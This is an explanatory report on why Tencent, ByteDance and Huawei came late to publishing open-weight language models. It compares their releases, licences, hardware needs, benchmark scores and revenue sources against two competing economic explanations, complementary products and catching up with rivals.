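# Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei as late entrants to open-weights AI

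## Who opened what, and why would a firm give a model away?

Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei are three of China's largest technology companies. All three build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, though each first built its business on other products. Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat and sells games, advertising and cloud computing. ByteDance is the company behind the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok, and it also runs the Doubao chatbot and a cloud business, Volcano Engine. Huawei sells telecoms equipment, phones, cloud services and its own Ascend AI chips. Between November 2024 and August 2025, each company published a large language model for anyone to download. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, and DeepSeek, an AI laboratory affiliated with a hedge fund, had already done so.

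Since then the three firms' release policies have diverged. Tencent released the weights of its flagship, Hy4, on 20 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Huawei has published openPangu-2.0-Pro, a 505-billion-parameter model, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). ByteDance has not released the weights of the models that power Doubao.

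A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set during training. A model has open weights when anyone can download those numbers and run the model on their own machines. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets* that the term does not imply that the maker has also published its training data or code. Press reports and the companies themselves often call open-weights models "open source". A closed model stays on its maker's servers, and people use it through an app or through an API, the paid interface that developers send requests to.

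The licence determines what a downloader may do with a model. Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, allows commercial use, modification and redistribution anywhere. A community licence is written by the company releasing the model, and limits who may use the published weights, where, or for what. Alibaba's first open models, for example, were free for researchers and for companies with fewer than 100 million monthly users, a limit that affects few companies other than Alibaba's largest competitors.

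Many of the biggest models are mixtures of experts (MoE), which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Such a model has both total parameters and active parameters, the ones used for a given token, and the difference matters for cost. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion total parameters but only 37 billion active ones.

### How late is late?

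Alibaba's cloud arm released Qwen-7B and a chat version of it on 3 August 2023, the first such release by a Chinese technology giant according to TechNode's *Alibaba open sources two large models with 7 billion parameters* (2023). A model twice the size, documented in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), followed within weeks. DeepSeek was also publishing models well before R1, released on 20 January 2025, made it famous. R1 was roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between the close on 24 January and the close on 27 January. Taboga, who compiled these figures, warns that other news moved markets in the same days.

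The table gives each latecomer's first large release.

| Firm | Model | Date | Total parameters | Time after Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | 389 billion | 15 months |
| Huawei | Pangu Pro MoE, with Pangu 7B to follow | June 2025 | 72 billion | almost 23 months |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS-36B | August 2025 | 36 billion | 24 months |

The sizes come from Tencent's technical report, *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series* and ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025). Tencent made its first large release more than a year after Alibaba but two months before DeepSeek's R1, so the reaction to R1 cannot explain it, though it could have influenced Huawei and ByteDance. ByteDance came last, with a comparatively small model. Jiang noted in *ByteDance unleashes open-source model to challenge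 AI systems from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud* that other Chinese firms had opened models with dozens of times more parameters.

Two earlier releases make Huawei's 2025 entry look more like a return than a late debut. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) described three Chinese language models of 2.6, 13 and 200 billion parameters, which the team had trained on a cluster of 2,048 Ascend chips. When the paper appeared in April 2021, the team was still looking for a way to give outsiders access. The project page, PCNL's *PanGu-α Introduction*, later offered the two smaller models for download under Apache 2.0, but it has no download link for the 200-billion-parameter model. The 13-billion-parameter model was nearly twice the size of the one with which Alibaba entered in 2023. It was not purely a Huawei release, because Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, led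 the team, with two Huawei groups and Peking University as major members.

Six months before it released Hunyuan-Large, Tencent published the code and weights of Hunyuan-DiT (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model that generates images from Chinese or English descriptions. An image generator competes in a different market from a general language model, so the release doesn't change Tencent's place in the table. But it shows that the company had no settled objection to publishing weights.

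### Free weights still need chips

To run a downloaded model, a user has to hold its weights in the memory of AI chips. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the weights take up 2 GB for every billion parameters. Many data-centre chips have 80 GB of memory, so dividing the size of the weights in gigabytes by 80 and rounding up gives a rough minimum number of chips.

| Model | Total parameters | Memory at two bytes each | 80 GB chips, at least | The same at half a byte each |
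|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36 billion | 72 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Hunyuan-Large | 389 billion | 778 GB | 10 | 3 |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | 505 billion | 1,010 GB | 13 | 4 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need working memory for the text they are processing, and that grows with the length of the text and the number of users. The mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not the memory needed to hold the model, because the next token may require any of the experts, so all of them have to stay loaded.

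The last column reflects the common practice of storing each parameter less precisely, which lowers quality somewhat. In *An Empirical Study of openPangu Quantization on Ascend NPUs* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter openPangu model averaged 66.4% on six reasoning and common-sense tests at two bytes per parameter. With the simplest rounding method, it averaged 66.1% at one byte and 64.9% at half a byte. A model seventy times larger may lose more or less than that, but the saving in chips is clearly worthwhile.

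Even so, someone has to buy or rent the chips. Taboga observes that once weights are public, no single vendor sets the price of using the model, and the cost of renting chips caps it. Money that might have gone to the model's maker can go to whoever supplies the hardware or hosting. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, while the use of open models grew very fast. Open models were only one cause, but they at least did not shrink the chip market the way investors had feared they would in January 2025.

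### What opening costs, and two reasons to pay

The main drawback of opening a model is that rivals can host it and undercut its maker, having paid nothing for the training. According to the developer site BestHub, this has happened in China, where Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud have sold low-priced coding subscriptions that run on open models. Moonshot AI, the Beijing laboratory that makes the Kimi models, has tried to recover some of the money through its licence. If a company that sells hosted models takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, including its affiliates' revenue, it must negotiate a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, citing Reuters reporting from August 2026, says Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of revenue in some of these deals and Alibaba was preparing similar terms for its next large Qwen model.

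This cost is higher for some firms than for others. Moonshot has little to sell besides its models, while a firm with a large cloud can host both its own model and its competitors' models.

The complement explanation starts from that difference. Two products are complements when people buy them together, like cars and petrol, and when one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. The programmer Joel Spolsky applied the idea to free software in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), with the rule "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." In one of his cases, which is close to Huawei's, the processor maker Transmeta paid Linus Torvalds to work on the free operating system Linux, because a processor is worth more when the software that runs on it costs nothing. Nvidia, a current example, praised open models in a July 2026 open letter, *Open Weights and American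 AI Leadership*. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, remarks that Nvidia stands to benefit when many parties train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips.

Spolsky also warns that buyers count the trouble of switching as part of a product's price. This matters for Huawei because a free model that runs well only on unfamiliar hardware still requires buyers to switch. A free model that runs equally well on any hardware avoids that problem but helps Nvidia as much as Huawei.

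Share prices offer some support for the idea. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in the listed Chinese laboratories that mainly sell models fell, Zhipu AI's by 35.1% and MiniMax's by 17.1%. Tencent's fell 1.3% and Alibaba's 0.7%. Taboga infers that diversified companies can earn money from a model through their other businesses, so a strong new competitor hurts them less. This interpretation rests on a few turbulent days of trading, and share prices provide no direct evidence about ByteDance or Huawei, which are not publicly traded.

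If the complement explanation is right, we would expect Huawei to open capable models and the software that makes them run well on Ascend, and to keep closed only what it sells as a product in itself. Huawei Cloud described much the same division in September 2025, when it said that openPangu helps developers use its computing power efficiently while a closed Pangu continues alongside. We would also expect Tencent to open models as long as WeChat, games, advertising and cloud bring in the money, and to write its licences to keep rivals in those businesses from profiting from the models.

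On this explanation, ByteDance should keep its best models closed because it sells access to them. Volcano Engine was handling 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026 and held 49.5% of the Chinese market for models hosted on public clouds, according to 纪 (2026), in *豆包2.1杀到生产现场*. A headline in DoNews' *火山引擎* a month later put ByteDance's annual recurring revenue from large models at $4 billion. The prediction is uncertain, though, because Volcano Engine also sells hosting, which is a complement of free models. The same premises could also imply that ByteDance should give Doubao's models away and charge for running them. The explanation holds for ByteDance only if customers pay more for the model than for the computing that runs it.

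Releasing a small open model while keeping the flagship closed is consistent with either view of ByteDance's business. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) points out that lightweight models suit only some uses, and that large firms' own platforms offer optimisations and computing power that smaller companies cannot copy.

The catch-up explanation is based instead on a firm's rank. A firm that is behind earns little from its model, so it loses little by giving it away, and it may gain users, outside improvements and a reputation. A leading firm has a model people will pay for, so it keeps the model closed. The gains in use can be large. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight, and that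 one of them was Tencent's. Alibaba partly fits the claim about leading firms. It began by opening small models and now, according to AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, releases a growing share of its Qwen flagships as closed models.

Other cases do not fit this explanation well. Meta, for years the best-known publisher of open weights, released its first closed model in April 2026, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Three months later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot held the top three places on one widely used index, so Meta seems to have closed without leading. A leader may also have good reason to open. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) sets out a mathematical model of an established developer whose customer can later switch to another supplier. When customers learn more from using one particular model, the developer at first gains by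 restricting openness to keep them. When that learning becomes stronger still, the developer does better with a low price and a more open model.

The catch-up explanation's predictions for the three firms depend on which competitors they are compared with. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports that Zhu Wenjia, a manager at Seed, ByteDance's model-building division, said on 3 December 2026 that the company still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by a clear margin. If the comparison is with the world's best models, all three firms should be opening their models, and ByteDance's closed flagship counts against the explanation. But ByteDance leads in sales of hosted models in China, so by that measure it should be closed, while Tencent and Huawei should be open.

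On that second measure, the two explanations predict the same pattern across the three firms, so we can't tell them apart by looking at who is open today, but we can by watching how that changes over time. If Tencent's models become the best, catch-up predicts that Tencent will start holding them back, while the complement explanation predicts that it will keep publishing them as long as its income comes from elsewhere. The complement explanation also predicts that Huawei will stay open even with a leading model, provided that chips remain what it wants to sell. If ByteDance lost its lead at home, catch-up predicts that it would open its best models, while the complement explanation predicts that it would keep them closed unless selling access to them had also stopped being profitable.

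## Why does Tencent publish the weights of its Hunyuan models?

When Tencent published Hunyuan-Large in November 2024, its chatbot, Yuanbao, had been running since February on a larger, closed model with about a trillion parameters, according to the technical report, *Hunyuan-Large*. In the introduction, the Tencent team describes providing "premium models" to users of its products and, separately, contributing to the community through open releases. Two years later, Tencent published its flagship model, Hy4, on terms that allow even ByteDance to use it. Tencent may therefore have different reasons for publishing its best model than for publishing models in general.

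### What Hunyuan-Large gave away

Hunyuan-Large has 389 billion total parameters and 52 billion active ones. Tencent trained it on 7 trillion tokens. Nearly 1.5 trillion of these, about a fifth, were synthetic, meaning other models had written them. The team generated questions from web pages, code and books, then rewrote the questions to be clearer and harder. Specialised models wrote answers, and a critic model filtered out the bad ones. Most of the synthetic data covered mathematics, programming and subjects on which little good text exists.

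The team chose the model's size by training small mixture-of-experts models, with between 10 million and 1 billion active parameters, and fitting curves that relate the computing budget to the best size and amount of data. The best number of active parameters grew as the budget to the power 0.53, and the best number of tokens as the budget to the power 0.5, so four times the computing calls for roughly twice as many of both. For Tencent's budget, the curves gave 58.1 billion active parameters and 5.6 trillion tokens. Because results change little near the optimum, the team settled on 52 billion and 7 trillion. This is a long extrapolation from test models with at most 1 billion active parameters, but competitors would otherwise have to pay for their own experiments to get this kind of result.

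Hunyuan-Large has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 16 specialised experts, of which each token uses one. During training, each expert can take only a limited number of tokens. If too many tokens are assigned to the same expert, the conventional method drops the surplus, and the model may lose important information. Tencent's "recycle routing" instead sends each surplus token to a randomly chosen specialised expert that still has room. For example, if each expert can take two tokens and three are assigned to expert 1, the third might go to expert 4. Expert 4 may not be the best match, but it still processes the token.

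The team also reduced the memory needed to run the model. As a language model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with the length of the text. In the standard design, each of the model's 80 attention heads, the units that look back at earlier tokens, would keep its own keys and values. In Hunyuan-Large, the heads share eight sets, which cuts the cache to a tenth, and each pair of neighbouring layers shares a cache, which halves it again. Together, these changes shrink the cache by 95%, which benefits anyone who hosts the model, including Tencent's competitors in cloud computing.

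Tencent compared the chat version with Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weights family, whose larger model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. These are some of the scores Tencent published on its model's download page.

| Test | Hunyuan-Large | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9 | 87.3 | 83.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 77.4 | 73.8 | 68.0 |
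| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 80.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 51.1 | 46.7 |

By these figures, Hunyuan-Large matched the best open model from the United States with about an eighth of the computation per token, though it was clearly weaker on hard science questions. The comparison is now out of date, as the download page for a later Tencent model, *Hy4 Preview*, lists a GPQA Diamond score of 92.3.

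### Whom the first licence restricted

Tencent released Hunyuan-Large under a community licence that it had written itself. Three of its clauses matter most, and they affect very different people.

| Clause | What it means | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| User threshold | A company whose products had more than 100 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission from Tencent | A few very large platforms, such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Meta |
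| Territory | The licence gives no rights in the European Union | Everyone there, from hobbyists to multinationals |
| Outputs | Nobody may use the model or its outputs to improve another AI model, except Hunyuan and models derived from it | Every user, but mainly other AI developers |

The threshold fits the complement explanation because it restricts Tencent's largest rivals in social media, games and advertising, but a start-up could ignore it. The clause on outputs restricts distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. Protecting the model this way is odd for a company that wants models to become cheap, and the clause is hard to enforce once people run the model on their own machines.

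The territorial limit looks more like caution about regulation, since it protects no obvious Tencent business. Tencent soon extended it from the European Union to the United Kingdom and South Korea, in the licence for its video generator dated 3 December 2024. Tencent (2025) kept all three exclusions in the licence for an image model released in September 2025. A public database of software licences lists the image model's licence as "source-available", a category for code that people can see but not freely use. The exclusions confused some users. In *Hunyuan License?*, a forum post, Arunderan asked whether someone living in the EU could use the video model at all, or post its videos on YouTube.

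### From closed flagships to Hy4

During 2025 Tencent mostly published smaller models. Hunyuan-A13B, released in June, has 80 billion total parameters, of which 13 billion are active. At the end of July Tencent (2025) added four dense models with 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Dense models use all their parameters for every token. Tencent published each one in a chat version and a base version for further training. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* entry, an outside assessment of the 7-billion-parameter model, confirms that both sets of weights are available and that the community licence applies.

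Tencent kept its flagship model, Hunyuan 2.0, closed. It launched the 406-billion-parameter model in December 2025 in its own apps and through its cloud's API. Dataconomy's *Tencent releases Hunyuan 2.0 with 406B parameters* (2025) mentions only a plan to open related technologies and models.

That same month Tencent reorganised its AI work under Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, and hired staff from ByteDance's Seed division. In February 2026 the team rebuilt its training systems. Tencent released the first resulting model, Hy3 preview, with its weights on 23 April, according to Futu's *Tencent HunYuan Hy3 preview released and open-sourced* (2026). The finished Hy3 followed on 6 July, with 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. Its Apache 2.0 licence has no user threshold, no excluded territories and no ban on distillation.

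Tencent published a preview of Hy4, a much bigger model, on 28 August 2026, the finished model on 4 November, and its weights on 20 November under Apache 2.0, TechNode reported. The download includes a compressed version and the base model. With Hy4, Tencent has published the weights of every language model it has released under the Hy name, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元Hy4正式开源，覆盖四大开源社区* (2026).

Hy4 flash, a smaller model for everyday office tasks, is the one exception to the permissive terms. Tencent released it on 16 November and published its weights two days later under a separate "Tencent Hy License", according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026). It has 224 billion total and 12 billion active parameters, so it needs less than a third of Hy4's memory and about a quarter of the computation per token. A competitor trying to undercut Tencent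 on price would probably prefer to host this model. Tencent may have kept its own licence for that reason, but the choice of licence alone doesn't prove it.

Hy4 is hard to run at home. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, put the preview's download at 1.56 terabytes. Even at one byte per parameter, it would need at least ten chips with 80 GB of memory each. Most users will rent those chips from a cloud company or pay someone else to run the model.

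#### How good are these models?

Much of the evidence comes from Tencent's own tests. For Hy3, 270 of its in-house experts rated answers without knowing which model had written them. Hy3 averaged 2.67 out of 4, against 2.51 for GLM-5.1, an open model from Zhipu AI. For the Hy4 preview, 163 Tencent experts judged 203 engineering tasks chosen by the company. The preview won 95 of the comparisons with the newer GLM 5.3 (46.8%), lost 82 (40.4%) and tied the rest. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The result against Moonshot's Kimi K3, 104 wins and 83 losses, is a little stronger, but chance would produce one like it about one time in seven. The preview was therefore about level with both rivals on these tasks.

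Tencent ran a better test on the finished model, Hy4. It recruited 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from other institutions, for a blind comparison on 579 tasks. Hy4 scored 3.04, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 2.97, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both scored 2.68. Tencent had trained Hy4 specifically for financial analysis, and the model's lead over DeepSeek was small.

According to Tencent's third-quarter results, Hy4 was the top-ranked Chinese model at its launch on Agent Arena, a leaderboard for models that carry out tasks.

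#### Safety after the download

In its announcement of 4 November, Tencent promised to release the weights and system cards within days, and stressed cybersecurity and biological safety. It published Hy4's system card together with the weights. 凤凰网科技 reported that the card covers the safety test methods, the results and the model's known risks.

When a model runs on Tencent's own servers, the company can watch for misuse and cut off accounts. It cannot do this to someone who has downloaded the weights, who can also retrain the model to weaken its built-in limits. Tencent supplies the tools for retraining because adapting a model is one of the main reasons to download it. Tencent therefore has to finish its safety tests before it decides to publish, because it cannot keep a dangerous ability from spreading afterward.

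### What Tencent gets in return

Tencent has never depended on selling models. In the third quarter of 2026 it reported revenue of 207.3 billion yuan. Almost a third of that, 66.5 billion, came from games. Another 43.0 billion came from advertising, and 63.7 billion from payments, other financial services, cloud computing and business software. If everyone who now pays Tencent for access to Hy4 switched to a competitor's copy of the model, Tencent's revenue would hardly change.

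Tencent uses the models mainly in its own products. It put the Hy4 preview into products including WorkBuddy, an assistant for office work; CodeBuddy, which helps programmers; Yuanbao; and ima. WorkBuddy has more than 10 million daily users and processes over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026). Tencent trains Hy4 on work that its own software engineers, game developers and finance analysts do, and tunes it together with these products. A competitor who downloads Hy4 gets the result of that training, but not WorkBuddy's users, its links to Tencent's workplace messaging app, or the data for the next version.

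Tencent's large models get few downloads. The page for Hunyuan-Large showed 422 in a month in September 2026, and the page for the main version of the Hy4 preview has shown 2,123. These counts cover a single site and leave out the compressed version, which Tencent's own instructions use. Hosted use is a better measure for models this large, and Axios counted one of Tencent's models among the five most used on OpenRouter in July. Access to Hy3 on OpenRouter started at $0.13 per million input tokens and $0.53 per million output tokens. At prices like these, Tencent gives up little income from each customer by publishing the weights.

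In February 2025, Tencent added DeepSeek's R1 to its main chatbot, Yuanbao, alongside its own models. This also suggests that Tencent cares more about the product than about whose model it uses, since a company that made its money by selling models would be unlikely to promote a competitor's. But the decision shows that Tencent was behind at the time, so it fits the catch-up explanation too.

虎嗅网's *Hy4，很好，很腾讯* (2026) asks why Tencent keeps building its own models when DeepSeek's are free and good, and notes that DeepSeek V4 Flash is cheaper. It answers that Tencent has committed enormous sums to computing and needs its own weights so that it can use what it learns from its products to improve the model. This is a convincing reason to build a model, but it doesn't explain why Tencent publishes the weights, since Tencent could use what it learns from WorkBuddy to improve a closed model just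 as well.

The same commentary points to a better reason, which is that much of Hy4 came from other open models. Tencent acknowledges that DeepSeek and GLM inspired the design. It took a form of sparse attention from DeepSeek, in which a small component selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens (about 0.2% of a million-token text) and the model ignores the rest. Zhipu AI contributed a method for reusing the selection across several layers. The main parts of the design are already public, so Tencent has little to hide. Tencent also benefits if other laboratories keep publishing, because the commentator warns that it would have trouble replacing DeepSeek's designs if DeepSeek stopped releasing them. However, no Tencent executive has given this as a motive, and DeepSeek may decide whether to publish regardless of what Tencent does.

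Tencent's explanations are short. With Hy3, it spoke of its "commitment to model openness and a multi-model ecosystem". The team was more specific in the note released with the Hy4 preview, writing that it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks" and crediting this approach with making Hy3 much better. Outside developers do find faults that a company's staff miss, but they would also find many of those faults through an API. Feedback therefore explains early release better than it explains open weights.

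Cloud computing gives Tencent a more direct way to earn from free models. Its cloud revenue grew 35% in the third quarter. In its results, Tencent attributes the faster growth to WorkBuddy and to its decision to devote more computing power to hosting models and renting out AI chips. Someone who downloads Hy4 may well rent the chips to run it from Tencent, though the Apache 2.0 license lets them rent from Alibaba or ByteDance instead.

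### Will it stay open?

Giving models away is becoming more expensive. Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, up 527% on a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). That was 39% of its revenue. Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%* reported that free cash flow, the money left after these investments, turned negative. Tencent said its operating profit would have been 83.3 billion yuan without its new AI products. Its adjusted operating profit was 68.1 billion, so those products cost it about 15 billion yuan in three months.

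James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told investors in November that cash spending would stay around its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Martin Lau, the president, said the new data centres were mainly for launching AI-native businesses, and could later train new models and generate tokens. If those businesses are products like WorkBuddy, publishing weights does them little harm. But if Tencent comes to rely on selling tokens to other companies, it will lose some income to every competitor that hosts Hy4, and will have the same reason as a specialist laboratory to close its models.

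The record since 2024 does not fit the catch-up explanation well. Tencent kept its best model closed while it was behind, in 2024 and again with Hunyuan 2.0 in 2025, and opened its best models as it caught up. When it promised Hy4's weights on 4 November, it already had the results of the finance test in which Hy4 scored above DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. It published the weights two days after telling investors that the model was among the best in China. Tencent is still catching up with the closed American models, though. The timing fits the change of leadership at least as well as it fits either explanation, since the permissive releases began with the first models that the reorganised team trained.

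The switch to Apache 2.0 doesn't fit easily with the complement explanation either, because Hy4's licence no longer restricts large rivals as Tencent's first licence did. The old restrictions may have stopped being useful, because ByteDance has strong models of its own, Alibaba has Qwen, and developers who can choose among several good free models have little reason to accept a licence that excludes Europe.

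## Why does ByteDance keep Doubao closed after releasing Seed-OSS?

ByteDance released Seed-OSS-36B under Apache 2.0 on 20 August 2025, when Tencent's licence still excluded Europe. More than a year later, the models behind Doubao are still closed. ByteDance could give Seed-OSS away partly because the model overlapped little with what the company sells in China.

### A small model, but not a cheap one

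ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models* (2025), the model's download page, lists 36 billion parameters, 12 trillion training tokens and a context of up to 512,000 tokens, the amount of text the model can work with at once. Seed-OSS is a dense model, so all its parameters are active. Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens. By that rule, Seed-OSS took about a fifth more computation to train than Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, although it has less than a tenth as many total parameters.

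Seed-OSS writes out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers, which takes time and computing power, so users can limit its reasoning with a "thinking budget". With a budget of 512 tokens, the model periodically notes how many tokens it has used and how many remain, and it answers when the budget runs out. ByteDance trained it on budgets that are multiples of 512 and recommends replacing any smaller budget with zero, which produces an immediate answer. Larger budgets raised scores on competition mathematics and programming, but scores on simpler instruction-following tasks only fluctuated.

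ByteDance describes Seed-OSS as "primarily optimized for international (i18n) use cases". The blog post *字节开源Seed-OSS模型,36B的理想尺寸,但中文好像不行* (勇哥AI笔记, 2026) says this mostly means English. Its author expected the model to be weak in Chinese but had not tested it. If the model is weak in Chinese, a competitor could not easily use it to build a Chinese rival to Doubao. ByteDance has not given this as its reason.

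The release contained an Instruct model, which answers questions and follows requests, and two base models, which were trained only to continue text. ByteDance included synthetic instruction data (tasks with worked answers) in the pretraining of only one of the base models. This data raised the score on the MATH competition problems from 61.3 to 81.7, and on MBPP, a test of short programs, from 74.6 to 80.6. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, the score fell from 35.2 to 31.7.

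The base model without this data is useful for experiments on later stages of training. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new method teaches a model to solve mathematics problems. If the model has already practised on many similar problems, the method may only bring out what it learned earlier. With both versions, the researcher can run the experiment on each and see how much of the gain depends on that earlier practice.

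### What ByteDance held back

ByteDance said at release that Seed-OSS matched or surpassed both competitors of similar size and its own closed Seed 1.6, Jiang reported. The company's own scores only partly support this, since Seed 1.6 did better on 13 of the 20 tests that list both models.

| Test | Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct (open) | Seed 1.6 Thinking (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 84.7 | 86.0 |
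| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands (software repairs) | 56.0 | 41.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.4 | 80.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.7 | 23.7 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 78.4 | 84.3 |

Seed-OSS's big lead over Seed 1.6 on software repairs depends on the tools used with it. With Agentless, a different set of tools, Seed 1.6 scored slightly higher, 48.4 to 47. So ByteDance released a model close to its best in mathematics and programming, but kept closed the one with more factual knowledge and better command of other languages. Seed 1.6 could also interpret images, according to AI Proem's *ByteDance's AI Legacy and Strategy*.

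### Trained on Chinese chips

On 3 December 2026, at a ceremony for ByteDance's scholarship programme, Zhu Wenjia of Seed revealed that the company had pretrained Seed-OSS on Chinese-made chips. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) contains the text of the talk. Zhu said the team had learned a lot from the work, which would help it train larger models on the next generation of Chinese chips, but did not name the chipmaker or say how many chips the team used or how reliably they ran.

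Seed-OSS may therefore have been partly a trial of new hardware. The trial would have been worthwhile even if the model earned nothing, so ByteDance would have lost little by giving the model away. This is an inference, since Zhu did not link the choice of chips to the decision to publish.

### What ByteDance sells

DoNews reported that Doubao had passed 100 million daily users by December 2025. ByteDance launched its current closed models, the Seed 2.1 series, on 23 June 2026. *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, 2026) reports that the company offers them in Doubao, in its programming tool TRAE and through Volcano Engine's API. ByteDance updates one version, Seed Evolving, every week or two.

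Volcano Engine, which has about half of China's market for hosted models, was handling 16 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025 and more than ten times as many a year later. It was among the first companies to cut prices in 2024, and cut them again in 2025. AI Proem put the cheapest tier of Doubao 1.6 at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens, about 63% less than its predecessor. Prices rose with Seed 2.1. According to DoNews' *字节跳动上线豆包Seed 2.1系列大模型* (2026), the Pro version costs 6 yuan for input and 30 for output, nearly four times the output price of Doubao 1.6's cheapest tier, and the Turbo version costs half as much as Pro.

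Tan Dai, Volcano Engine's president, defended the higher prices in an interview, *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices, will decide the MaaS race* (Cheng, 2026). Tan said the old models had been worth little and the new ones create more value for customers. Tan called token revenue the most important measure of the business and said Volcano Engine bases prices on what the tokens are worth to a customer rather than on a target profit margin.

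Tan said that Seedance, ByteDance's closed video generator, accounted for more than half of this business, but Tan expects language models to be the larger market in the long run. Publishing the language models would therefore put less than half of today's token revenue at risk, but Tan is counting on that part for growth.

### How rival hosts would lower the price

A company can charge much more than it costs to run a model only while nobody else sells the same model. Suppose it costs ByteDance 10 yuan to generate a million output tokens with Seed 2.1 Pro, and it charges 30. The other 20 yuan has to cover training and profit. If the weights were public, another cloud company could sell the same tokens for 15 yuan and still make money. ByteDance would then have to lower its price or lose customers.

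Zhipu AI and DeepSeek have given up much of their open models' hosting in this way. On 16 September 2026, outside companies handled about 75% of OpenRouter traffic to Zhipu's GLM-5 and about 70% of that to DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). Eight companies offered GLM-5. OpenRouter makes it unusually easy to switch hosts, so these shares probably overstate what ByteDance would lose among Chinese businesses that already use its cloud.

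Prices for open models have also fallen relative to closed ones. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that open models' share of the tokens businesses use had risen from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending had dropped from 6% to 4% (cited in 李 2026, *中国大模型，不想只卖API了*). On these figures, a token from an open model used to bring in about half as much as one from a closed model, and now brings in less than a fifth. Zhang Youyu, a researcher at Peking University, told 李 that when many companies host a model, its price falls towards the cost of running it. Zhang also pointed out that Chinese models do more of the simple bulk work for which customers pay less, so openness explains only part of the gap.

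A company that publishes its weights can still earn money from an API. Zhipu's revenue rose almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, to 954 million yuan, and 86.5% of it came from its API and developer platform. Zhipu raised prices three times during the year, and the gross margin on its API business went from slightly negative to 24.6%. Demand was growing fast enough to support both Zhipu and its competitors. But Zhipu started from a small base, while ByteDance already has a leading share of its home market to protect.

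ByteDance would also keep some hosting income, since Volcano Engine could sell access to ByteDance's open models as it does to other companies'. Outsiders would find it hard to estimate how much of its current revenue would remain. EconoTimes reported an estimate of $4 billion a year, but that figure also covers cloud computing and related businesses.

### What ByteDance's managers say

ByteDance's leaders have talked much more about how they train models than about why they keep them closed. At a Seed meeting in July 2026, founder Zhang Yiming ruled out distillation and said the company should sacrifice some short-term gains for longer-term goals, even if its models fell behind Chinese competitors for a while. *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* (杨, 2026) takes this account from The Information, which had spoken to two employees. *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型* (罗, 2026) adds that Zhang objected to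 using other companies' outputs to gain a temporary place on a leaderboard.

ByteDance's ban on distillation goes back to 2023, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, but not ByteDance, of distilling its Claude models. Yicai reported that ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, denied in August that outside pressure was behind the policy. ByteDance enforces the ban by looking for unusual API use and filtering other models' outputs out of its training data.

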